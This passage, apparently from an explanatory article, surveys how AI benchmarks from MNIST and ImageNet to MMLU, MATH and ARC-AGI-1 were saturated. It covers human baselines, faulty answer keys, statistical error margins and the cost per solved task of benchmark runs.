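# How fast hard AI reasoning benchmarks have been solved, and at what cost

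## What a benchmark score measures and what it costs to produce

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks can be photographs to label, exam questions, grid puzzles or research mathematics. For more than a decade, researchers have built benchmarks on which the best existing systems do badly, and newer systems have then reached near-perfect scores, sometimes over many years and sometimes within months. That record is decent evidence of how fast AI is improving, but every score has a margin of error and costs money to produce, and published comparisons often omit both figures.

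### Tasks, scoring rules and test sets

The simplest score is the share of tasks a system gets right, and small changes to the scoring rule can change it a lot. ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories that was the standard test of computer vision in the 2010s, has two common rules. Under "top-5", a system is right if any of its five guesses per photograph matches the label, while under "top-1" it gets a single guess. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports a small network with an error rate of 12.75% on top-5 and 32.64% on top-1.

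Tasks that take many steps need a harness, which is software that gives the model tasks, stores its notes and passes on its actions. The harness can affect a score more than the scoring rule does. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a set of small games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with a minimal harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long sessions.

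If a model's training data contains test tasks or close copies of them (researchers call this contamination), the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Organisers guard against this by withholding tasks. ARC Prize publishes one set in full. A second set is semi-private, meaning that ARC Prize does not publish it but does send its tasks to commercial model providers during testing, because their models cannot be tested any other way. The providers must agree not to retain the data, but ARC Prize concedes that some leakage may still happen. Only a few trusted parties get access to the fully private set, which ARC Prize uses for its competition.

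Scores on different sets are not interchangeable, even when the designers meant the sets to be equally hard. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reported signs that the public evaluation tasks of the first ARC-AGI were easier than the private ones. The organisers could not say whether the cause was contamination, overfitting, small samples or bad calibration. For ARC-AGI-2, they now accept an outside team's score only if its public and semi-private results are within three percentage points of each other.

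### Three events called "solved"

People who say that AI has solved a benchmark may mean that the best system has scored above a human baseline, that it has reached the highest achievable score, or that the best systems' scores are now too close to separate them.

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people under stated conditions, and it changes if either does. On the first ARC-AGI, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two testers scored 97% and 98% and between them solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers recruited members of the public and kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved, so the human score is 100% when the testers' results are combined. But ARC Prize's *ARC AGI 2* gives the average person's score on the public evaluation tasks as 66%. A system scoring 80% would be well above the average tester but well below the testers combined. Organisers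 can also pick a threshold themselves. ARC Prize set the threshold for its grand prize at 85% because, in its reasoning as quoted by *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, this was high enough to count as solved while allowing for imperfections.

The ceiling is the highest score a system can really reach. It lies below 100% when some tasks or answer keys are faulty. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. A system that always named what was in the photograph could therefore score at most about 88% on top-1. Yet the largest models had passed 90% by 2022, so if the relabelling is right, they must have been matching some of the wrong labels. The ceiling is itself an estimate. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared two independent relabellings.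 They put the share of wrong labels at 11.1% and 15.7%, and disagreed on 14% of the images about whether the original label was right.

Faulty tasks also pile up among the ones that systems still fail, because a wrong answer key penalizes every system that answers correctly. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 of Guo's supervised classifiers got wrong, 61% of those with a clear annotation had a wrong label. The effect seems milder in newer material. *MMGist* (2026) ran 12 models on 23,250 questions about images, found 695 that no model answered correctly, and confirmed by hand that 27.8% of these were defective. So when a leading system is stuck at 93%, faulty tasks may account for much of the remaining 7%. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) traced most of the remaining errors on most of the older language benchmarks it examined to bad questions, but still found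 that almost every model made genuine mistakes on almost every benchmark after the clean-up.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) names two ways a benchmark can fail to tell the best systems apart. In saturation, the best systems score near the benchmark's ceiling. The paper computes an index of saturation from the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked systems. In stagnation, the best systems score far below the ceiling, and the benchmark may distinguish systems again when a better kind of model arrives. Reaching human level implies neither state, because systems can still differ from one another above the human score.

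On ImageNet, models clearly passed the human baseline long before the benchmark stopped being informative. In February 2015, He and colleagues reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, against a published human figure of 5.1%, and claimed the first result better than a person's. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) still held that top-1 accuracy was not completely saturated. They had a panel review all 676 apparent mistakes of one large model on a subset with several accepted labels per image. The panel threw out 298, mostly because the model was right or the label was bad, and judged about 40% of the remaining 378 to be errors that would be obvious to a person. By 2026, Akhtar and colleagues described most new models as near the ceiling. The comparison is a little loose, because the human figure is for top-5 error and the later argument is mostly about top-1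 accuracy.

### How much a score can wobble

Deciding whether two systems can be told apart takes some statistics. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of tasks that its makers could have written. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. When each task is simply right or wrong, the standard error, the typical size of that difference, is

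SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

where s is the score as a fraction and n the number of tasks. A system that scores 75% on 100 tasks has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or about 4.3 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here from about 66.5% to 83.5%. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

Comparing two systems adds uncertainty because chance affects both scores. If both score around 75% on separate draws of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 6.1 points, so one needs a lead of about 12 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Miller recommends giving both systems the same tasks and analysing the difference task by task. The same tasks tend to be hard for both systems, so some of the chance variation cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the lead needed falls to about 8.5 points.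 *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

Running the system several times on each task also makes the score more precise, but only up to a point. Repeats average out the model's randomness but don't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of tasks. In Miller's example, where task difficulty is spread evenly, a second attempt at each task removes a third of the variance, and more attempts can remove at most two thirds in total. Repeats also cost money. ARC Prize uses a single run.

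### How a run is priced

Commercial providers charge by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word, and they charge more for the text a model produces than for the text it is given. The cost of a run is the number of tokens per attempt times the price per token, times the number of attempts.

Simon Willison's weblog lists GPT-6 Astra's prices as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Suppose a puzzle takes 8,000 tokens to describe and the model writes 40,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers. The input costs $0.08 and the output $2.00, so one attempt costs $2.08, and a benchmark of 100 such puzzles costs $208. Four attempts at each puzzle would cost $832. If the model wrote only 1,000 tokens per puzzle, the single-attempt run would cost $13.

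These are retail prices, which ARC Prize also uses. They leave out the cost of training the model and include any profit or loss the provider makes. If the provider cuts its prices, the same run costs less even though the computation is the same.

Until fairly recently, testers had few decisions to make that affected the cost of a benchmark run. A language model read the question and answered, and the cost depended on the model and the length of the question. This changed with test-time compute, which is computation used while answering, such as longer reasoning or many sampled attempts, rather than during training. Many providers now offer a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. A tester can also sample dozens of answers and take the most common one. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) points out that generating 16,000 tokens costs 32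 times as much as generating 500. These choices affect the cost of a run and usually the score too, which became widely known when ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's o3 model at two levels of compute in December 2024.

A single score therefore shows how a model performs at only one compute budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that on some benchmarks a model does nearly as well with a fixed budget as with a much larger one, while on others the fixed-budget score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. It recommends reporting scores over a range of budgets. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that when teams spend different amounts on systems that act over many steps, the better score may only reflect higher spending. It cites an audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi which found that papers on agent benchmarks disclosed essentially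 nothing about the cost of their runs.

More spending does not reliably raise the score, though. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, accuracy peaks before the largest budget and then declines. A higher effort setting also does not always cost more. With the minimal harness on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra got its best score, 62.7%, at maximum effort for $26,098, while the run with reasoning set to "none" scored 35.2% and cost $49,791. Presumably a model that thinks less per move needs more moves, and each one adds to the cost.

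### Cost per task, cost per solved task and the frontier

Cost per task is the money spent running the system divided by the number of tasks attempted, including those it failed. Cost per solved task is the cost per task divided by the success rate. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the same ratio for a single problem and gives the reasoning: if each attempt costs C and succeeds independently with probability R, a correct answer takes 1/R attempts on average, so its expected cost is C/R. When R is zero, the cost is infinite.

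The ratio is harder to interpret for a whole benchmark, because a system that scores 60% may solve the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time and never the other 40, however often it retries. Retrying also helps only if someone can recognise the right answer. Erol and colleagues calculate the ratio for each problem separately. They use a human expert's estimated fee wherever it is lower than the cost of using any model, so the figure stays finite even when no model can solve the problem.

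Neither cost figure identifies the best system, because buyers may weigh score and cost differently. They can still rule out any system that is "dominated", meaning that another system scores at least as well for less money, or better for the same money. The systems that remain form the cost-performance frontier. The idea comes from production economics, where Farrell used it in 1957 to compare producers by what they got out of their inputs. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* allows a similar comparison by plotting score against cost per task, with a line joining one model's results at different reasoning levels.

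Here are four invented systems, each run once on the same 100 tasks.

| System | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | $0.10 | $0.33 | Yes |
| B | 60% | $0.60 | $1.00 | Yes |
| C | 55% | $1.50 | $2.73 | No: B scores higher for less |
| D | 80% | $8.00 | $10.00 | Yes |

A costs the least per solved task but fails 70% of the tasks. D has the best score, but its total cost is $800, compared with $60 for B. D solves 20 more tasks than B for the extra $740, or $37 per additional task, well above its average of $10 per solved task. That may still be cheap for someone who needs those 20 tasks done.

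B leads C by only five points, and the standard error of that difference, calculated without comparing them task by task, is about seven. On another 100 tasks C might well score higher than B, which would put C on the frontier, so it may not be the waste of money it appears to be. D's 20-point lead over B is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation for it.

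## Image and language benchmarks, 1998 to 2023

Yann LeCun and colleagues released MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, in 1998, with 60,000 small images for training and 10,000 for testing. In their own comparison, a plain linear classifier misread 12% of the test digits and the best neural network 0.7%. The usual estimate for people is about 0.2%. No system came near that until 2012, when Dan Cireșan, Ueli Meier and Jürgen Schmidhuber got down to 0.23% by averaging 35 networks. That is 23 mistakes on the 10,000 test digits, against about 20 for people, a difference well within chance.

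Both teams used convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image, so a filter that detects a stroke can find it anywhere. ImageNet's annual competition, which began in 2010, was much harder, with photographs in 1,000 categories. The winning top-5 error that year was 28.2% (Russakovsky et al., 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). In 2012 a deep convolutional network now called AlexNet reached 16.4%, nearly ten points ahead of the next team. It had more layers than LeCun's networks and was trained on 1.2 million photographs using graphics processors. By 2014 all the top teams relied heavily on convolutional networks, and the winner's error was 6.7%.

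The human error rate of 5.1%, which He and colleagues beat with 4.94% in February 2015, came from one person. This annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more at about one a minute, with 13 sample pictures beside every category name. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% wrong. On 1,500 images the standard error of the 5.1% is about 0.6 points, so the February result was effectively another tie. ResNet, which won that year's competition with 3.57%, was the first to lead by a convincing margin. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits it as the first to beat people, which is wrong on the dates because the 4.94% result came earlier.

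Much of the machines' advantage came from knowing all the categories. Of the annotator's mistakes, 37% came from confusing similar categories, such as the more than 120 breeds of dog, and 24% from not realising that a category existed. By contrast, small or thin objects and photo filters caused about a third of the network's mistakes. Kaiming He and colleagues warned that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general.

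### Reading comprehension and sentence pairs

In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a system answers a question about a Wikipedia paragraph with a stretch of text from that paragraph. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) scored answers in two ways. Exact match requires the same words as a reference answer, ignoring articles and punctuation. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough", both its words are correct but it has only two of the reference's four words, not counting "the", so it scores 67% on F1 and zero on exact match. The researchers' first model, a logistic regression on hand-designed features, scored 51.0% on F1 in June 2016.

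In January 2018, Microsoft and Alibaba announced that their systems had passed the human exact-match score of 82.3. The best system passed the human F1 score of 91.2 in September, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). A month later, *BERT* (Devlin and colleagues, 2018) reported an F1 score of 93.2, 1.5 points above the previous leader.

BERT's method mattered more than its lead on SQuAD. Earlier systems learned mostly from labelled examples of each task. BERT first learned to fill in missing words in a large body of unlabelled text, a step called pretraining, and then needed only brief further training on each task. On SQuAD 2.0, which added over 50,000 questions that the accompanying paragraph doesn't answer, the best score was 66.3 in May 2018. BERT raised it to 83.1 in October, and by March 2019 systems had passed the human score.

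Pretraining also took systems past the human score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks released in April 2018. The tasks include judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) gives a starting score of 70.0, while *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) gives 66.5, for a system built on ELMo, a pretrained model that preceded BERT. BERT scored about 80. In May 2019, Nangia and Bowman measured the human score at 87.1, when the best system scored 83.9. About six weeks later, in early July, the best system scored 88.4.

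Wang and colleagues had already prepared a successor, SuperGLUE. They collected about 30 proposed tasks, tested BERT and people on the suitable ones, and dropped any that were too easy for BERT or that people could not do without long training. On the remaining eight tasks, BERT with some extra training scored 71.5, while people scored 89.8. Google's much larger T5, with 11 billion parameters to BERT's 340 million, closed most of that gap within months, scoring 88.9 in October 2019. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score in January 2021 with 90.3.

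| Benchmark | Released | Early score | Human baseline | Baseline reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (error) | 1998 | 12% (linear), 0.7% (best network) | about 0.2% | about 2012 |
| ImageNet (top-5 error) | 2010 | 28.2% | 5.1% | 2015 |
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 2016 | 51.0 | 91.2 | September 2018 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 2018 | 66.3 | about 89.5 | March 2019 |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 66.5 or 70.0 | 87.1 | by July 2019 |
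| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | January 2021 |

SQuAD's 51.0 is from version 1.0, which differs slightly from 1.1.

### Who the humans were

The human baseline for SQuAD came from crowdworkers who were paid $9 an hour and advised to answer five questions every two minutes. Rajpurkar and colleagues took one worker's answer to each question as the "human prediction" and marked it against the other workers' answers, which gave 86.8 F1 on the first version's test set. The workers disagreed mostly about how many words to include. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) lists a human score of 91.2 for version 1.1, while *NewsQA* (2016) reports 80.7 using a different method. The best published model in late 2016 scored 77.8, about 3 points below the lowest of these human scores and about 13 below the highest.

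The workers who took the GLUE tests got short instructions and 20 examples per task. On one task, spotting duplicate questions from the website Quora, BERT had 364,000 training examples and beat the workers by more than 12 F1 points. Nangia and Bowman couldn't write short instructions that matched the official labels, which suggests that BERT's advantage came partly from learning the labellers' habits. When they limited BERT to 500 training examples per task, its average score fell from 80.5 to 68.5. On items where all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7 and BERT 83.5, a human lead of 10.2 points, up from 6.6 on all items.

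*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) describes similar problems with SuperGLUE's human baseline. On six of the tasks, people answered only 100 test questions, while systems answered all of them. On BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions, people scored 89.0% and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%. The standard error of the human score alone is about three points, so the system's 3.4-point lead may be due to chance. On another task, the people who answered earned $3.60 an hour.

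Systems also found shortcuts. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could correctly label 53% of the sentence pairs in one GLUE task from the second sentence alone, when guessing would get about a third. Negation, for instance, was a strong hint of a contradiction. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang had added a distracting sentence to SQuAD paragraphs, and the average F1 of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), a study of 3,765 benchmarks, reviews wider literature that reports similar problems. GLUE also included a diagnostic set to test particular features of language. Systems scored 0.42 on its correlation scale, where people averaged 0.80, even as the headline GLUE score passed the human one.

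Raising the SQuAD score from 51 to 93 took real advances, and pretraining proved useful far beyond that benchmark. But the dates when models passed the human scores are weak evidence of when machines could read as well as people.

### Exams, mathematics and reasoning in steps

The next benchmarks were meant to last longer. In September 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU, about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25%. MMLU has no large training set, so a model must rely on knowledge from pretraining. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, scored 43.9%. Crowdworkers scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks's team estimated that experts would score 89.8%. The team used the 95th percentile of real test-takers where such figures existed and informed guesses elsewhere, so the expert figure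 doesn't come from any group taking the whole test.

MATH followed in March 2021, with 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions that require a written-out final answer. The best model got 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues judged that solving MATH by scaling up models would be impractical if trends continued. That October, OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 easier word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. It has no measured human baseline, but its makers thought a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem. GPT-3 got about a third right after training on the set. Its score rose to 55% when it generated 100 solutions for each problem and a second model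 picked the most plausible.

In 2022, a new way of prompting models raised these scores more than any other change. In ordinary few-shot prompting, the tester shows the model several questions with their answers and then asks a new question. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google included written reasoning in the examples, and the model then wrote out its own reasoning before answering. They called this chain-of-thought prompting. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so a five-step problem is hard to solve within the one or two tokens of an answer. Writing out the steps spreads the computation over many tokens and lets each step build on the previous one. With Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, the method raised the GSM8K score from 17.9% to 56.9% without further training. Small models gained little or nothing from it.

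Majority voting builds on this. The tester has the model solve the same problem many times, with some randomness, and takes the most common final answer. Suppose a model finds the right answer 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. In 64 attempts, the right answer gets about 26 votes and the most common wrong answer about 6, so the vote is almost always right even though most attempts are wrong. If the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one, voting makes things worse. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues, also at Google, raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from about 57% to 74% with 40 samples per problem. Unlike OpenAI's earlier method, voting needs no second model to judge the solutions, but it does need answers that can be compared, so it suits mathematics much better than essays.

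Google combined these ideas in Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. In June 2022 it scored 33.6% on MATH with one attempt per problem and 50.3% when the most common answer from 64 attempts was used, far above what forecasters had expected a year earlier. The 17-point gain from voting required generating 64 times as much text, an early example of using more test-time compute to raise a score.

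GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 86.4% on MMLU and 92% on GSM8K. Researchers at Microsoft measured 42.5% on MATH with single attempts, still well below the medallist's score. OpenAI had included the training problems from GSM8K and MATH in GPT-4's training data. This is a legitimate use of a training set, but it makes comparisons less fair to models that had seen only a few examples.

Google claimed the first score above MMLU's expert estimate in December 2023, with 90.0% for Gemini Ultra. The model sampled 32 chains of thought per question and took a vote, falling back to a single answer when the vote was too close. In the usual format, with five examples and one direct answer, it scored 83.7%, below GPT-4. The date when a model first passed the expert estimate therefore depends on how much compute is allowed per question, and on the estimate itself, which is partly a guess.

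OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, a reasoning model, to produce a long chain of thought on its own before answering. In September 2024 the company reported that o1 scored 94.8% on MATH and about 92% on MMLU. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 reached 97.3% on a 500-problem subset of MATH in January 2025. Scores on MATH had risen from 6.9% to near the maximum in less than four years.

### Faulty answer keys

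By then, errors in the answer keys were interfering with measurement. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes a manual check of 5,700 MMLU questions, named MMLU-Redux, and estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. In virology, 57% of the questions checked contained errors. A perfectly knowledgeable system might therefore score only about 93 or 94%, which leaves almost no room above o1's score.

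About 5% of GSM8K questions are invalid, according to an earlier review cited in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025). Revising the set moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-last to second in one ranking, which is a good reason not to read much into the order of models near the top. *Fantastic Bugs* also describes a method that flags suspicious questions for experts to review, and 42% of the 50 most suspicious turned out to be faulty. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 42% as the share of all GSM8K questions that are invalid, which appears to be a misreading of that result.

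ImageNet's creators had estimated from 1,500 test images that 0.3% of labels were wrong. Volkov and colleagues later found 40 times that rate in the validation images, presumably because they checked more carefully. One photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a nearly identical snake, and a reverse image search traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Giving each image only one label also caused problems, because a third of the images show objects from several categories. The official label typically reflects the search query that found the picture. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for nearly 40% of images, annotators chose another label at least as often as the official one.

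### Harder sets and adversarial filtering

Benchmark makers mostly responded by building harder sets. MMLU-Pro (2024), for example, has ten options per question instead of four and puts more weight on reasoning. Accuracy is typically 16% to 33% lower than on MMLU, and two GPT-4 models that were one point apart on MMLU are nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. By early 2026, according to Stanford HAI, the top 15 models on MMLU-Pro all scored above 87% and were within about four points of one another.

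Another way is adversarial filtering, in which the makers run existing models on candidate questions and keep the ones the models get wrong, which can make starting scores very low. *ReCoRD* (2018), a reading test that later became part of SuperGLUE, used such a filter. At launch, the best system scored 46.7 F1, against 91.7 for people. QANet, a Google system that scored 84.6 F1 on SQuAD, got 37.8. It scored lower partly because ReCoRD's questions are harder and require common sense, but also because the filter had removed many of the questions that systems like QANet could answer. By the time of Declerck and colleagues' review, the five leading SuperGLUE systems all beat people on ReCoRD.

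SWAG and HellaSwag, two benchmarks by Rowan Zellers and colleagues, show the filter's effect more directly. Both ask for the most sensible continuation of a short description. The researchers generated wrong endings by machine and kept those that a classifier mistook for real ones. SWAG appeared in August 2018 with a best score of about 59%, and BERT scored 86% two months later. Zellers and colleagues then repeated the procedure with better generated text, using BERT as the classifier. They released HellaSwag in May 2019, and BERT scored 47% on it, compared with about 96% for people. BERT's score was lower because the questions were harder, not because the model had become worse at common sense. GPT-4 scored 95% on HellaSwag in 2023.

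BIG-Bench began in June 2022 as a collection of 204 tasks from about 450 authors, on subjects from chess to social reasoning. That October, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater, and called them BIG-Bench Hard. Those models had answered without a chain of thought, so the selection showed only that the tasks were hard when models were prompted that way. In the paper that introduced the set, adding a chain of thought raised the score of OpenAI's Codex from 56.6% to 73.9%, above the average rater's 67.7%. Anthropic reported 93.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Google researchers then replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one, and in early 2025 the best reasoning model scored 44.8% on the new set.

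Filtering also lowers the ceiling, since faulty items pile up among the ones that models fail. Guo writes the share of wrong labels after filtering as

θ = πc / f

where π is the share of wrong labels before filtering, c the fraction of wrongly labelled items that survive, and f the fraction of all items that survive. Keeping only the ImageNet photographs that one standard network gets wrong leaves about a quarter of them, and the share of wrong labels rises from 11% to 28%. By construction, that network now scores zero. With stricter filters, the error rate grows by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of survivors halves. When all 66 of Guo's supervised classifiers had to fail, only 11% of the survivors were what a benchmark maker would want: correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier could name.

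Careful human checking after filtering can prevent many labeling errors. For ImageNet-A, annotators selected clear photographs of single objects from those that a network had misclassified. In Guo's audit, about 10% of its labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the photographs taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers, even though 2,280 doubtful images had been removed.

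## ARC-AGI-1, 2019 to 2024, and the o3 result

Adversarial filtering makes a benchmark hard for the models used as the filter. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, wanted a benchmark that would stay hard for any system that depended on extensive practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) criticized AI researchers for treating skill at particular tasks, such as chess or video games, as intelligence. This works well enough for people, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must be good at learning. But a machine's developers can write the skill into its program, or train it on so much data that it rarely meets anything new. Chollet called this "buying" skill. A score obtained this way reveals little about how the system would handle a task nobody had prepared it for.

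He defined intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without some weighting terms, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

Skill is how well the system does the task after practising. Generalisation difficulty is high when the practice material reveals little about the situations in the test. Priors are the information about the task that the system starts with, and experience is the useful information it gains by practising. If two programs with the same priors reach the same skill at a new card game, one after 10 games and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent on this task.

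Chollet did not claim that this was the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a short commentary, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. The formula leaves out computation. Chollet mentioned that computing power, time and energy could be added, but he thought efficiency with information was the more useful target for research. Five years later, when OpenAI's o3 used thousands of dollars' worth of computation on a single puzzle, that expense did not count against it under the definition.

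### The puzzles

Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system. Chollet therefore built a test intended to keep priors and experience small and roughly equal for everyone, so that the share of tasks solved can serve as a proxy for intelligence. He called it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, and it is now called ARC-AGI-1.

Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which the second grid follows from the first by some rule. The test-taker gets a new input grid and must construct the output grid, including its size. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use up to 10 colours. An answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet allowed three tries, and the later competitions allowed two.

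Here is a simplified, one-row version of one of his examples, with R for a red cell, B for a blue cell and dots for empty ones.

```
Demonstration 1:   R . . . . B   →   . . . . R B
Demonstration 2:   B . . R . .   →   B R . . . .
Test:              . . B . . R   →   ?
```

"Move red four cells to the right" explains the first demonstration but not the second, where red moves two cells to the left. "Slide red towards blue until the two touch" explains both, so the answer to the test is `. . B R . .`. The real task has two-dimensional grids and shapes made of several cells, so the solver must also work out which cells belong together and which way to move them.

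People tend to see this quickly because they already think of the world as made of objects that persist, move and bump into each other. Developmental psychologists call a small set of such assumptions Core Knowledge and believe they are innate. Chollet limited ARC to four kinds: objects, goal-directed behaviour, small numbers and basic geometry. The sliding puzzle uses objects and geometry, and it helps to imagine that red is heading for blue. In other puzzles, the solver must find the shape that appears most often, or extend a diagonal line that bounces off an obstacle. None of them requires language or anything learned at school.

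Chollet acknowledged that ARC had only 1,000 tasks, many of which might overlap, so it could be open to shortcuts that did not require intelligence. He planned public competitions partly to find such shortcuts. He also said he had no evidence that a high score would predict usefulness at anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly objects that a benchmark built so tightly around one kind of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

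### Searching through programs

The first public competition ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on a later benchmark, 913 teams competed for $20,000 in prizes, and the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force program search.

In this method, a person first writes a library of small grid operations, such as mirroring the grid, cropping it to its largest object or changing one colour to another. The computer strings these operations together in every possible order, runs each resulting program on the demonstration inputs and discards any that fail to reproduce the demonstration outputs. Then it applies a surviving program to the test input. With a library of 100 operations, there are 10,000 programs of two steps, a million of three and 100 million of four, so longer rules quickly take too much computation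 to find. The search also cannot find a rule that needs an operation missing from the library.

The computer learns nothing here. In Chollet's terms, the library's programmer has supplied many priors. This was still the main approach to ARC for about three years, and it had the potential to score higher than 20%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) says that brute force can solve 50% or more of ARC without any AI. A search with unlimited computing power could in principle solve much more, so the Kaggle competitions limit how much computation an entry may use.

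### Language models that answer directly

For years, large language models did worse than the 2020 search. GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 scored close to 0% and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). In the 2024 tests, the models received each puzzle with minimal instructions and wrote out the answer. Chollet, who had by then co-founded ARC Prize, explained the low scores by comparing a language model to a store of millions of small programs. He argued that a prompt retrieves a program that fits, but the model cannot combine several into a new one when a puzzle requires it.

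OpenAI's GPT models took four years to get from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize used those figures to sum up the whole period, but other models scored higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14% in mid-2024, and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 18% that September. The following table combines two sets of results that ARC Prize published in 2024.

| System | Public evaluation set | Semi-private set |
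|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's program sampling | 42% | 43% |
| Winner of Kaggle 2020 | 39% | 17% |
| o1-preview | 21.2% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% |
| o1-mini | 12.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% |

The 2020 winner's score fell by more than half on tasks its author could not have seen. Reasoning at length helped o1-preview beat GPT-4o, but o1-preview took 70 hours to finish the 400 public tasks, compared with 30 minutes for GPT-4o. Claude did nearly as well as o1-preview in about a tenth of the time.

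### Sampling thousands of programs

Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, scored 43% with GPT-4o, which scored 5% when it answered directly. For each puzzle, he had GPT-4o write 2,048 Python programs that might turn the inputs into the outputs, instead of asking it for the output grids. He ran the programs on the demonstrations and had GPT-4o try to fix some of those that came close. He then submitted answers from the most promising programs.

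As in the 2020 search, the software can check candidate programs against the demonstrations. A program that moves red four cells to the right fails the second demonstration of the sliding puzzle, so the software can reject it without knowing the answer to the test. But GPT-4o proposes programs that look plausible given the puzzle, instead of trying everything from a fixed library. Thousands of plausible guesses are much more likely to include a correct program than thousands of arbitrary ones.

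Greenblatt found that accuracy rose by a roughly constant number of points each time he doubled the number of programs. ARC Prize estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per task. That is nearly 16 doublings from 2,048, at about 2.7 points each if "beating" means reaching the 85% that ARC Prize required for its grand prize.

Others soon improved on his score. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub*, published on 18 December 2024, lists Jeremy Berman's 53.6% as the record on the semi-private set. Berman also had a language model write programs, but he gave the best ones back to the model over several rounds and asked for better versions.

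### Training on the test puzzle

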